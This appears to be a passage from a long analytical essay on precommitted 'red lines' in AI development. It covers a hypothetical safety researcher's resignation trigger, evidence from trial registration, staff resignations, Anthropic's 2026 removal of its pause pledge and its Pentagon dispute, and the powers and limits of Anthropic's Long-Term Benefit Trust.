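Other people must be able to confirm that the trigger has occurred without asking Dana how she feels about it. The dates keep her from waiting for one more release and show that she drew the line before she knew what would happen. Her manager has to be told because, as Schelling's argument implies, a threat gives her no leverage over people who haven't heard it. The two outsiders are included because they won't have spent the year socializing with her colleagues.

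The outsiders will know when the company releases a model, but not whether Dana's team had finished the test beforehand. She could promise to tell them at each release whether it had, if her contract allows even that. If it doesn't, they can only ask her whether she still thinks she is keeping her word.

### How gradual change gets past it

Suppose the pathogen test takes six weeks. At each of the next four releases the company wants to cut it by 15%, each time for a sensible reason, such as better software. Dana's trigger refers to the January 2027 protocol, so the first cut would oblige her to resign over a change she thinks is reasonable. Instead, she amends her line each time, following her own revision rule. After the fourth amendment the test takes just over three weeks, a reduction she would have refused if anyone had proposed it at the start.

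The company could also release a "preview" to 9,000 users, or run the full test on an earlier version of the model. This could happen without anyone there trying to outwit her, because people under deadline pressure look for whatever the rules still allow.

Dana can partly fix this by comparing each proposed change with the original line instead of last year's. She might rule out any test shorter than five weeks unless an outside biologist agrees that it is as good. That would stop the drift at the second cut. But it wouldn't help if the next model were dangerous because it could break into power stations, since her line covers only the danger she had in mind when she wrote it.

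### Evidence for writing it down first

Medical researchers have faced a similar temptation. A trial of a heart drug can measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure, and a researcher who chooses the main one after seeing the results has a good chance of finding one that improved. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers state their main outcome in advance.

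*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by a US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials had been registered, and only two (8%) showed such a benefit. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so almost half might have counted as successes if the researchers had been free to pick their outcome afterwards.

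Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. Ordinary heart care was improving over the same period, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out one other explanation, that later trials had compared drugs with proven treatments instead of placebos, because about the same share used placebos before and after 2000 (60% and 64%).

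Psychologists have studied something closer to a personal red line. Peter Gollwitzer calls it an implementation intention, a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y". In an experiment he published with Veronika Brandstätter in 1997, students agreed to write a report over the Christmas holiday. About three-quarters of those who specified when and where they would write it finished on time, compared with a third of the rest. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, pooled 94 tests and found an average effect of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is large for an intervention that takes so little effort.

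Effects outside the laboratory can be much smaller. Milkman and colleagues (2011) studied letters telling a company's employees about free flu shots. About 33% of employees whose letter gave only the clinic details got vaccinated, compared with 37% of those whose letter also prompted them to write down a date and time.

These plans help people do things they still want to do. The students wanted to hand in their reports, and presumably few of the employees had strong reasons to avoid the clinic. Dana, by contrast, may no longer want to resign, and may sincerely believe that her old line was naive. If-then plans work well against forgetting and procrastination, but nobody has shown that they work against co-optation.

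The registry evidence doesn't fully apply to Dana's case either. Medical journals can refuse to publish an unregistered trial, and any reader can compare the registered outcome with the reported one, but nobody is obliged to check Dana's line. Managers who know her trigger can also stop just short of it, whereas patients' hearts don't respond to what the researcher registered. Writing the line down is still worthwhile because she will at least have to admit to changing it, even though it won't make her keep it.

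### Staff who have published conditions for leaving

Very few AI company employees are known to have published in advance the conditions under which they would quit. Carlsmith came close when he wrote publicly, before starting at Anthropic, that he expected to be free to publish his views on AI and would treat losing that freedom as a strong reason to leave. Other people therefore know what might lead him to quit. But he would be the judge of whether he could still write as freely as he wanted, and having a strong reason to leave is a weaker commitment than promising to do so.

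Carlsmith knew that working at Anthropic might distort his views, but he deliberately stopped short of committing to learn nothing that would bring him closer to his colleagues' opinions. He saw too little reason to mistrust his future conclusions. He was directly rejecting the Ulysses argument, and his position is respectable because he had only a suspicion about how Anthropic might affect him.

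Karnofsky also declined to draw a precise line when an interviewer asked him at what level of capability Anthropic would halt development, saying, "I don't think I can draw a line in the sand." He spoke only about what he would do if he ran an AI company. If an AI could do unlimited harm and there were concrete signs that it wanted to, he would want no part of it. In less clear cases, he would ask what a pause could achieve, since it might persuade governments to act or might just get the company laughed at.

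His objection is a good one against red lines based on a model's score in a single test, but it is weaker against lines about how a company makes decisions. Someone who can't say which capability would justify stopping may still be able to say that she will resign if the company hides a test result from its board.

Staff also have practical reasons to keep their red lines private. A manager who knows that an employee will resign over a skipped test may leave her out of the decision, and another company may prefer to hire someone less likely to cause trouble. Some insiders may therefore have written red lines that only a friend or spouse has seen. These could still influence the person who wrote them, but they give no leverage over the company, and outsiders can't count them.

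Many more people have explained why they resigned than have said in advance what would make them resign. Saunders looked for a way OpenAI could proceed that he was comfortable with, took proposals to people in power, and felt ignored. He had planned to leave mostly quietly, to avoid making trouble for colleagues who stayed, until the exit agreement destroyed his remaining trust. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and then wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. Coxon gave his reasons as he left.

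Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 over the company's new agreement with the Pentagon. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. She isn't known to have said beforehand that she would leave over such an agreement. Her resignation is good evidence that she had a limit and acted on it, but that limit can't have influenced the negotiations unless she had warned her superiors in private.

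Signing an open letter commits a person to even less. *Pacing the Frontier*, from July 2026, is a public position that binds no signatory. Someone who signed it in July and helped speed up her employer's next model in August might look inconsistent, but she wouldn't have broken a promise. To turn her signature into a red line, she would have to say what she would do if her company ignored the letter, and by when. The signatures are still useful because they show worried employees how many colleagues agree. Several people who resigned together would be harder to ignore than one.

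### What resigning gives up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation in decline. People can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty delays exit, which gives voice more time to work. He pointed out that the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, although they would have been the most effective critics. Something like this happened at OpenAI after the argument over its Preparedness Framework.

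An insider who resigns gives up her access to test results and her place in meetings. She also loses the threat of resigning, which may have been the main reason anyone listened to her. A red line lets her keep that threat while she stays, so in Hirschman's terms it uses the possibility of exit to strengthen voice.

The largest known use of this tactic at an AI company came in November 2023, when more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying that they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. The letter had a clear trigger, a stated action and an audience that was paying close attention. Within days, Altman was back and most of the directors were gone. The letter did not concern safety testing. The staff used the tactic against the directors who were supposed to restrain the chief executive, and no comparable group is known to have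 used it to delay a dangerous model.

Hirschman also described how conscientious people can become trapped in an organisation. When its failures would harm everyone, leaving doesn't protect a member from them, so she may stay to prevent something worse. The more alarming things become, the stronger that reason seems and the harder it is to leave. Hirschman was thinking partly of officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in President Johnson's administration. He drew on an account by James Thomson, a former official, of how colleagues "domesticated" such doubters by treating them as the house dissenters. Everyone listened to them politely, but could predict their objections and discount them.

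An AI safety researcher could easily spend years in that position, feeling useful because people let her object. By setting a red line, she decides in advance when "it would be worse without me" stops being a good enough reason to stay.

Resigning can also fail to communicate anything. Saunders likes to think that, had he worked on the atomic bomb, he would have resigned once it was clear that Hitler wouldn't get one, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did. Rotblat kept to his principles and left the project in late 1944, but he agreed to let colleagues believe that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so the scientists who stayed learned nothing from his departure. Szilárd instead petitioned the president, but the petition never reached him, and neither man prevented the bombing of Hiroshima.

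### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Companies draw red lines too, and Anthropic has drawn two that came under severe pressure. It first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the original policy defined levels of model capability and the safeguards needed at each one. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on them.

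The old wording was less blunt than most people remembered. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outstripped its ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures. The commitment had a trigger and an action, but Anthropic would have judged its own compliance.

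Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, an anonymous critical page, quotes the new reasoning that if one developer paused while others pressed ahead without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe". According to *Time* magazine's report on the change, Anthropic would now delay only if its leaders judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under that rule, a company in second place would never have to delay, however dangerous its model.

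The new version replaced the pledge with a list of recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and regular risk reports with provisions for external review. Anthropic (2026) said that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years, and that the changes would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Outsiders may learn more about its models than they did under the old policy if the external reviewers are independent and Anthropic publishes their findings, but a report that a model is dangerous doesn't oblige anyone to stop building it.

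Speaking for himself, Karnofsky defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset at the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast", but said the impression that the policy bound Anthropic in this way had always been misleading. Anthropic could revise the policy at any time, and the text had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones.

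His account is probably accurate, and it shows what was wrong with the pledge. Pausing puts a company at a disadvantage mainly because its competitors carry on, so an exception for when competitors don't cooperate covers most of the situations where the promise would be needed. Dana's red line would be just as weak if she promised to resign over a skipped test unless other companies were skipping theirs. The policy had a rule for revisions, but it left the decision to Anthropic's board, which only had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

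In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. He points out that Karnofsky, who argued for the new approach, wasn't at the company when it made the old commitments. As Seip might have expected, the founders had bound colleagues who joined later, including Karnofsky.

Readers also disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. In the LessWrong discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter cited an earlier description of such commitments, under which a company would delay development if it needed time to put safeguards in place. The commenter thought it would be odd if that silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". But the same description included a warning that such commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone, leaving only the responsible companies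 to follow them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. He asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* then asked where he had said so in advance. The request was fair, because critics can rewrite their positions afterward just as companies can. At least one critic had objected earlier. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit*, a LessWrong post from before the change, complained that the policy didn't strictly require a pause and predicted that Anthropic would continue without sufficient safeguards rather than pause.

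Anthropic removed the pledge before any model was publicly known to have triggered it. This was much less embarrassing than refusing to pause when the policy plainly required it. Any red line can fail this way if nothing restricts when whoever set it may revise it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

On the day version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, who was demanding that the company drop a different red line.

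The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 and signed a $200 million contract that July. According to Anthropic's account, relayed in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department insisted in September 2025 on having Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The line Anthropic later defended was therefore the result of a negotiation.

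Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from a court opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. At the meeting on 24 February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept, and the company refused on the 26th.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two restrictions. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to weapons that select and attack targets without a human because current AI isn't reliable enough. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national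 defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to help make the technology more reliable.

Amodei's red line on fully autonomous weapons could change if the systems became reliable enough, but he didn't say how reliable they would have to be or who would decide. Human oversight could also weaken gradually without crossing the line, because a weapon that needs a person to approve each target isn't fully autonomous, even if that person has two seconds to decide and approves every one.

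According to Amodei, the department threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force the company to remove its safeguards. He observed that the last two threats contradicted each other, because the department would be treating Anthropic as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it. He wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede to their request."

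The day after the refusal, President Trump announced that Anthropic would be removed from all federal systems, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the company would sue. He apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post and offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost while the military moved to other products, but he kept the two restrictions.

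The designation bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, so it put far more at risk than the $200 million contract. Anthropic estimates its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian news report, but no court has confirmed this. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November.

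The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under the narrower law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) quotes CNN's report that she found the department had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and failed to give it a hearing beforehand.

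On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute behind it covers manipulation by "any person" and, as the majority read it, requires no hostile intent. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered part of the contract.

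In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The same report quotes Judge Lin's finding that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government. Announcing a red line publicly makes it embarrassing to retreat, but it can also embarrass the other side, which may have more power to retaliate.

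On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, arguing in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. No decision was known by early December 2026. Until the court decides, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. The ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using Claude, and contractors can still use it for unrelated business.

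The Pentagon hasn't softened its position either. The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on television that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk. *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an account of the interview on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, quotes him as saying that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development. His description is much broader than the two restrictions described in the appeals court's opinion, which seems more reliable.

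Anthropic kept refusing even after the government made serious threats and carried out several of them. It's less clear what the refusal achieved. The department signed with OpenAI almost immediately and, according to the same report, kept using Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. Outsiders can't check how anyone uses a model on a classified network, so they can verify only that Anthropic refused to sign the clause.

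### Why one line held and the other didn't

Anthropic's leaders could have dropped either red line, and in the same week they dropped one and kept the other, the military restrictions. They didn't keep those restrictions because they were harder to undo. Nothing outside the company forced them to keep the restrictions, and there was considerable outside pressure to drop them.

The argument about competitors also doesn't separate the two cases neatly. Anthropic decided that pausing alone might make the world less safe, because less careful developers would carry on. It could have reasoned that refusing the Pentagon alone would leave the work to a less careful supplier, and OpenAI's deal would have seemed to confirm this. Amodei instead wrote that Anthropic wouldn't knowingly provide a product that put soldiers and civilians at risk. That commitment is about the company's own conduct, so it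 holds whatever OpenAI sells. The pause was meant to make the world safer, so people could object that it wouldn't work.

Cost probably mattered more. Anthropic could lose its military business and still sell Claude to nearly everyone else, whereas a long pause would have threatened its place among the leading AI companies and the value of everybody's shares. Even Carlsmith, who thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world, is wary of counting on it to do the right thing when that would cripple its business.

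The two demands also took different forms. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to accept or reject a contract clause by a Friday, and customers, recruits and Anthropic's own staff would have seen acceptance as surrender. Nobody set a public deadline for the pause pledge, so Anthropic could choose when to replace it, and could do so in a long document that also contained some real improvements. Much of the argument afterwards was about whether Anthropic had ever promised to pause at all.

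Two cases can't show which of these differences was decisive, but they suggest that a line is more likely to last if it concerns something the person or company will refuse to do, so that "someone else will do it anyway" is no excuse, and if there is a plain yes or no answer to whether it has been crossed. Anthropic could have given its pause pledge some of these qualities by promising a year's public notice before weakening it. It would then have had to announce in February 2026 that it planned to drop the pledge in 2027, and keep the pledge until then.

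## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: its powers and who can override them

Even with a year's notice, Anthropic's own board would have decided whether to weaken the pause pledge. The company's main safeguard against a board that cares too much about profit is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees own no shares in Anthropic and choose most of its directors. Since 2023, people have argued about whether the trustees could use that power in practice if the founders, staff and investors didn't want them to.

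### A company that may put the public first

In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, and many directors own shares. When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, it argued that these arrangements all push directors to favour the stockholders' financial interests. Customers and suppliers can protect themselves by negotiating price and terms. But most people who would suffer in an AI catastrophe have no contract with the company that caused it, so the company has little commercial reason to consider their losses.

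Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance stockholders' profits against the interests of people the company materially affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors can postpone a profitable model on those grounds without wronging the stockholders.

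The directors can also release the model and say they struck the balance differently. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, so someone harmed by the model can't use this law. At a listed company, the stockholders who sue must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A court will generally accept an informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest. Anthropic acknowledged that the legal form lets directors consider the public without making them accountable to the public.

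### What the trustees hold

Anthropic created the Trust to supply that accountability. Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it is a "purpose trust", which serves a purpose rather than named people. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for people such as somebody's grandchildren, who can take them to court if they misuse it. Anthropic's trustees must use their powers to see that the company combines profit with its mission and takes account of the people it affects.

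Because a purpose can't sue, the trust agreement gives the right to enforce the Trust's purpose to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. If the trustees neglected public safety, enforcement would fall to the company and its long-standing investors, who might have profited from the neglect.

The trustees' power comes from a single Class T share, which entitles them to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Under the original plan, they would choose one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed and the company raised more money. Anthropic thought a young company worked best with simple governance, and outside checks would matter more as its models grew more powerful. By 2026, the board had seven seats and the Trust was entitled to fill four.

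The trustees don't run anything themselves. If Dana's company had had a trust like this when it shipped a model without her pathogen test, the trustees might not have heard about it in time. Anthropic has to notify its trustees before taking certain major actions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous LessWrong author, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Both are quite different from an ordinary product launch.

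If somebody did tell the trustees, they could ask for Dana's results. Anthropic's trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, though the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidentiality or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The trustees could then urge the directors to withdraw the model. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace the ones they had elected and hope that the new board would withdraw it.

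Dismissing the chief executive would take just as many steps. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes that the prospectus gives the Trust no direct power to do it. The trustees would need a majority of directors to vote for his dismissal, and directors must use their own judgement about the company's interests, whoever elected them. A director who enjoys the job may listen carefully to the trustees because they can remove her, but she has less reason to if she is wealthy and sits on several other boards.

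This procedure is too slow to stop a launch that is a few days away. It might work for a problem that lasts months, such as a chief executive who keeps cutting the testing budget. Anthropic said in 2023 that it didn't expect the Trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It expected the trustees to ensure, for instance, that leaders had an incentive to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks and secure them against hostile states, even if that meant not being first to market.

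### Who the trustees are supposed to be

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now elect their successors to one-year terms, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views. As chief executive, Dario Amodei therefore has a say, but no vote, in choosing the trustees, who pick most of the directors who could dismiss him.

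Anthropic calls the trustees "financially disinterested". When it announced that the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke had joined them, it explained that trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors (Anthropic, 2026). A trustee would lose nothing from a delay that cost Luis $600,000. Based on the experiments with plaintiffs and auditors, this should make trustees better judges of whether a delay is needed.

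A trustee who holds no equity can still be paid. A large annual fee wouldn't make her care about the share price, but it might make her want to be re-elected. Trustees could also work for charities that hope for donations from Anthropic's founders and staff, who have pledged shares worth many billions of dollars. These interests are weaker than Luis's, because a trustee can lose a fee or a donor without losing most of what she owns.

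Friendship may affect the trustees too. Morley and his colleagues say the design aims for a close working relationship with the company as well as some independence. Trustees who rarely visit will depend on managers for information, but frequent visits may lead trustees to see things as the managers do. Meeting evaluators without their managers present would help with both problems.

### Six directors and a casting vote

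Before the listing, ordinary stockholders elected two of the seven directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei. Investors with voting preferred shares elected a third, Yasmin Razavi. The Trust was entitled to the other four seats but had filled only three, with the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. (loops inferred by elimination that the Trust had chosen Liddell.)

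On a full board, four directors chosen by the Trust could outvote the other three. With one of those four seats empty, a disagreement between the two groups would end in a three-to-three tie. The charter then let the chief executive break the tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

If Hastings, Narasimhan and Liddell had wanted to delay a model and the other three directors had wanted to release it, Dario Amodei's casting vote would have led to its release. The trustees had a majority of the seats on paper, but their directors would have needed to persuade Razavi or one of the Amodeis to support a delay.

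A conflict of interest would presumably have stopped Amodei from casting the deciding vote on his own dismissal. The Trust's directors might still have been unable to remove him, because a tied motion normally fails.

The trustees could have solved this problem by filling the seat. But even on a full board they would have had a majority of only one, and they would have lost it if one of their four directors resigned or disagreed with the other three.

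### The listing and its five classes of shares

Anthropic went public a few weeks later. On 18 November it set the price at $83 a share, with trading to begin on Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Two days after that announcement, it said the sale had closed with 1,127,000,000 shares sold (Anthropic, 2026), for about $93.5 billion. The usually reported figure of $81.3 billion leaves out the 147 million additional shares that the banks running the sale bought under their option.

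A private sale of $26 billion in shares went ahead alongside Anthropic's IPO. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, name Google, Microsoft and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD among the buyers. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, adds Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers financing to pay for it. A long pause could reduce the value of such investors' shares and also lose them orders.

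The listing also changed who votes on what. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's newsletter, compares the seven drafts of the prospectus. The first contained no special share for the founders. A later draft added Class F, the single share that gives Founder LLC, the co-founders' company, its 50.1% of the general vote.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits | When it ends |
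|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, at one vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes | No end date |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None | When Class F ends |
| F | Founder LLC | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | None | When fewer than three founders have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days |
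| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, plus Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | None | No end date |

General matters include electing the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. If the board still has seven seats, Founder LLC can decide who fills three of them. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

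This gives the co-founders far more votes than their stake in the company would. In September 2026 they together owned about 1.7 billion Class A shares, according to a list in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Lichtenberg reports that the 846.8 million shares in the Public Benefit Fund are about 5% of the company, so the founders own roughly a tenth. They have pledged to give away 80% of that, which would leave them with about 2%. Founder LLC would still have 50.1% of the general vote, and Lichtenberg writes that a founder can give away up to 98% of her shares and keep her say in how the LLC votes.

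Each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that any four of the seven can therefore direct its 50.1% share. If no majority agrees, the share follows the split among Class A voters. As founders leave, fewer are needed for a majority. If only three remained, any two could control the vote, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei if both stayed.

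### How firm the Trust's majority is

Readers of the press coverage could easily think that two different groups control Anthropic. Five days before the prospectus came out, Kahn (2026) called the Long-Term Benefit Trust "the trust that controls its board" in the headline of *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. According to Wise's headline, seven people would control the voting power.

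The Trust and Founder LLC have power over different votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October, states on its cover that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", who together will be a majority of the board. Founder LLC's 50.1% vote doesn't apply to the election or removal of those directors. Financial Express reports the same division of power, based on the amended prospectus.

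The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the full prospectus, wrote that one of the Trust's seats is "trickier" than the rest, reportedly because the Trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to fill it. If so, the trustees can choose three of the seven directors freely but need the committee's consent for the fourth, which they need for a majority.

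Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have independent directors choose board candidates, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, attributes Anthropic's exemption to the Trust's power over the board. Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee, where she could help decide whether the Trust gets its fourth director.

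That wouldn't necessarily give her a veto, because the other members might outvote her. Most candidates will probably suit everyone, so the rule would matter mainly if the trustees wanted a director likely to vote against the founders. The committee could then withhold consent, leaving the seat empty and the board split three to three, as they were before the listing. If Anthropic's charter still gives the chief executive the casting vote, he would win the disagreement.

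### Ways around the trustees

Other people can also change the Trust's powers, and some can do so without its agreement. The rules have changed since 2023, and the known descriptions of them were written at different times.

| Route | Who has to agree | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated amendment | Trustees and stockholders | Morley and colleagues described it when the Trust was new |
| Amendment with the board | Trustees and directors | Open only until the Trust could elect a majority of directors |
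| "Failsafe" | A large enough supermajority of stockholders, without the trustees | The required share was designed to rise over time |
| Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock | Trustees, and supermajorities of several share classes | loops found this in the charter as amended in September 2026 |
| Overruling the Trust | Founders and employees together | Mowshowitz reports this from the October 2026 prospectus |

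The failsafe has attracted the most criticism. The required supermajority seems to have been high already before the listing. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, a machine-written summary and so a weak source, quotes an older charter with two ways of changing the Trust from late 2025 onwards. One involved 75% of the founders' own voting stock, and the other required 85% of all voting power.

By September 2026, loops could find nothing in the charter that let other stockholders override the Trust, and guessed that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement. This makes some sense under Delaware law, where directors normally have to propose a charter change before stockholders can vote on it, and a class of shares generally gets its own vote on any change that would damage its rights. A board chosen by the trustees might refuse to propose weakening their powers. An override that works without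 the trustees' consent therefore probably has to rest on something they agreed to beforehand.

Such an agreement could be in the trust agreement or in a separate Voting Agreement to which the Trust seems to be a party. Neither document was public on 7 October 2026. According to loops, the Voting Agreement might even oblige the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways. The listing may since have led to the documents' release, because US companies usually have to file their main governance contracts when they go public. The charter, the prospectus and the prospectus's earlier drafts are public, but until a copy of the agreements can be checked, the public record covers the Trust's powers fairly well and their limits poorly.

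If the old 85% rule still applied and counted Class F votes, outside investors could no longer use it by themselves. Founder LLC has 50.1% of the general vote, so nobody could reach 85% without its support. With that support, investors would need another 34.9 points out of the remaining 49.9, or about 70% of the Class A vote. The founder share would then protect the Trust from investors but make it more dependent on the founders.

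In the route Mowshowitz describes, the founders themselves can overrule the Trust if the employees agree. Employees vote through their Class E shares, and he says they get these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. An employee who has pledged $2.4 million of shares would have far more influence over the Trust's future than one who has pledged nothing.

It's unclear which way those employees would lean. People who give away most of their shares may care more about the public than their colleagues do, and they may have joined Anthropic because they feared AI. But, like Luis with his pledge, they would also think about their charities' losses, and might vote to overrule cautious trustees in the belief that this was generous.

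Requiring the employees' agreement is still better than letting the founders act alone. The founders would have to make their case to several thousand people, some of whom know more about the company's models than the trustees do. But employees depend on the company for their jobs, most own shares, and some may be personally loyal to the founders. They might side with the founders as readily as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in 2023.

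This arrangement will probably end when the founders' control does. The Class F share disappears after five of the seven founders have gone, and Class E disappears with it. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. The Standard reports that the board will then split into three groups of directors with overlapping three-year terms, which would also slow any investor trying to take control. But the prospectus sets no date for this, and the founders might stay for twenty years. Anthropic thinks AI may transform the world much sooner than that, which could happen before there is an independent check on it.

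The trustees could also lose the Class T share itself. According to the prospectus, if the share passed to someone who wasn't bound by the Trust's mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but the new owner could choose directors who interpreted those provisions differently.

### Whether the Trust has real power

Morley teaches law at Yale, and Berger and Simmerman are partners at Wilson Sonsini, which also worked on Anthropic's listing. As Anthropic's outside lawyers, the three designed the Trust, so they aren't neutral, but they know how it is meant to work. They begin their case with the founders' belief that AI may soon be immensely powerful while few laws restrain the companies building it. The founders also thought Anthropic couldn't lead on safety without leading commercially, and they wanted a structure that committed the company to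 safety and still let investors make money.

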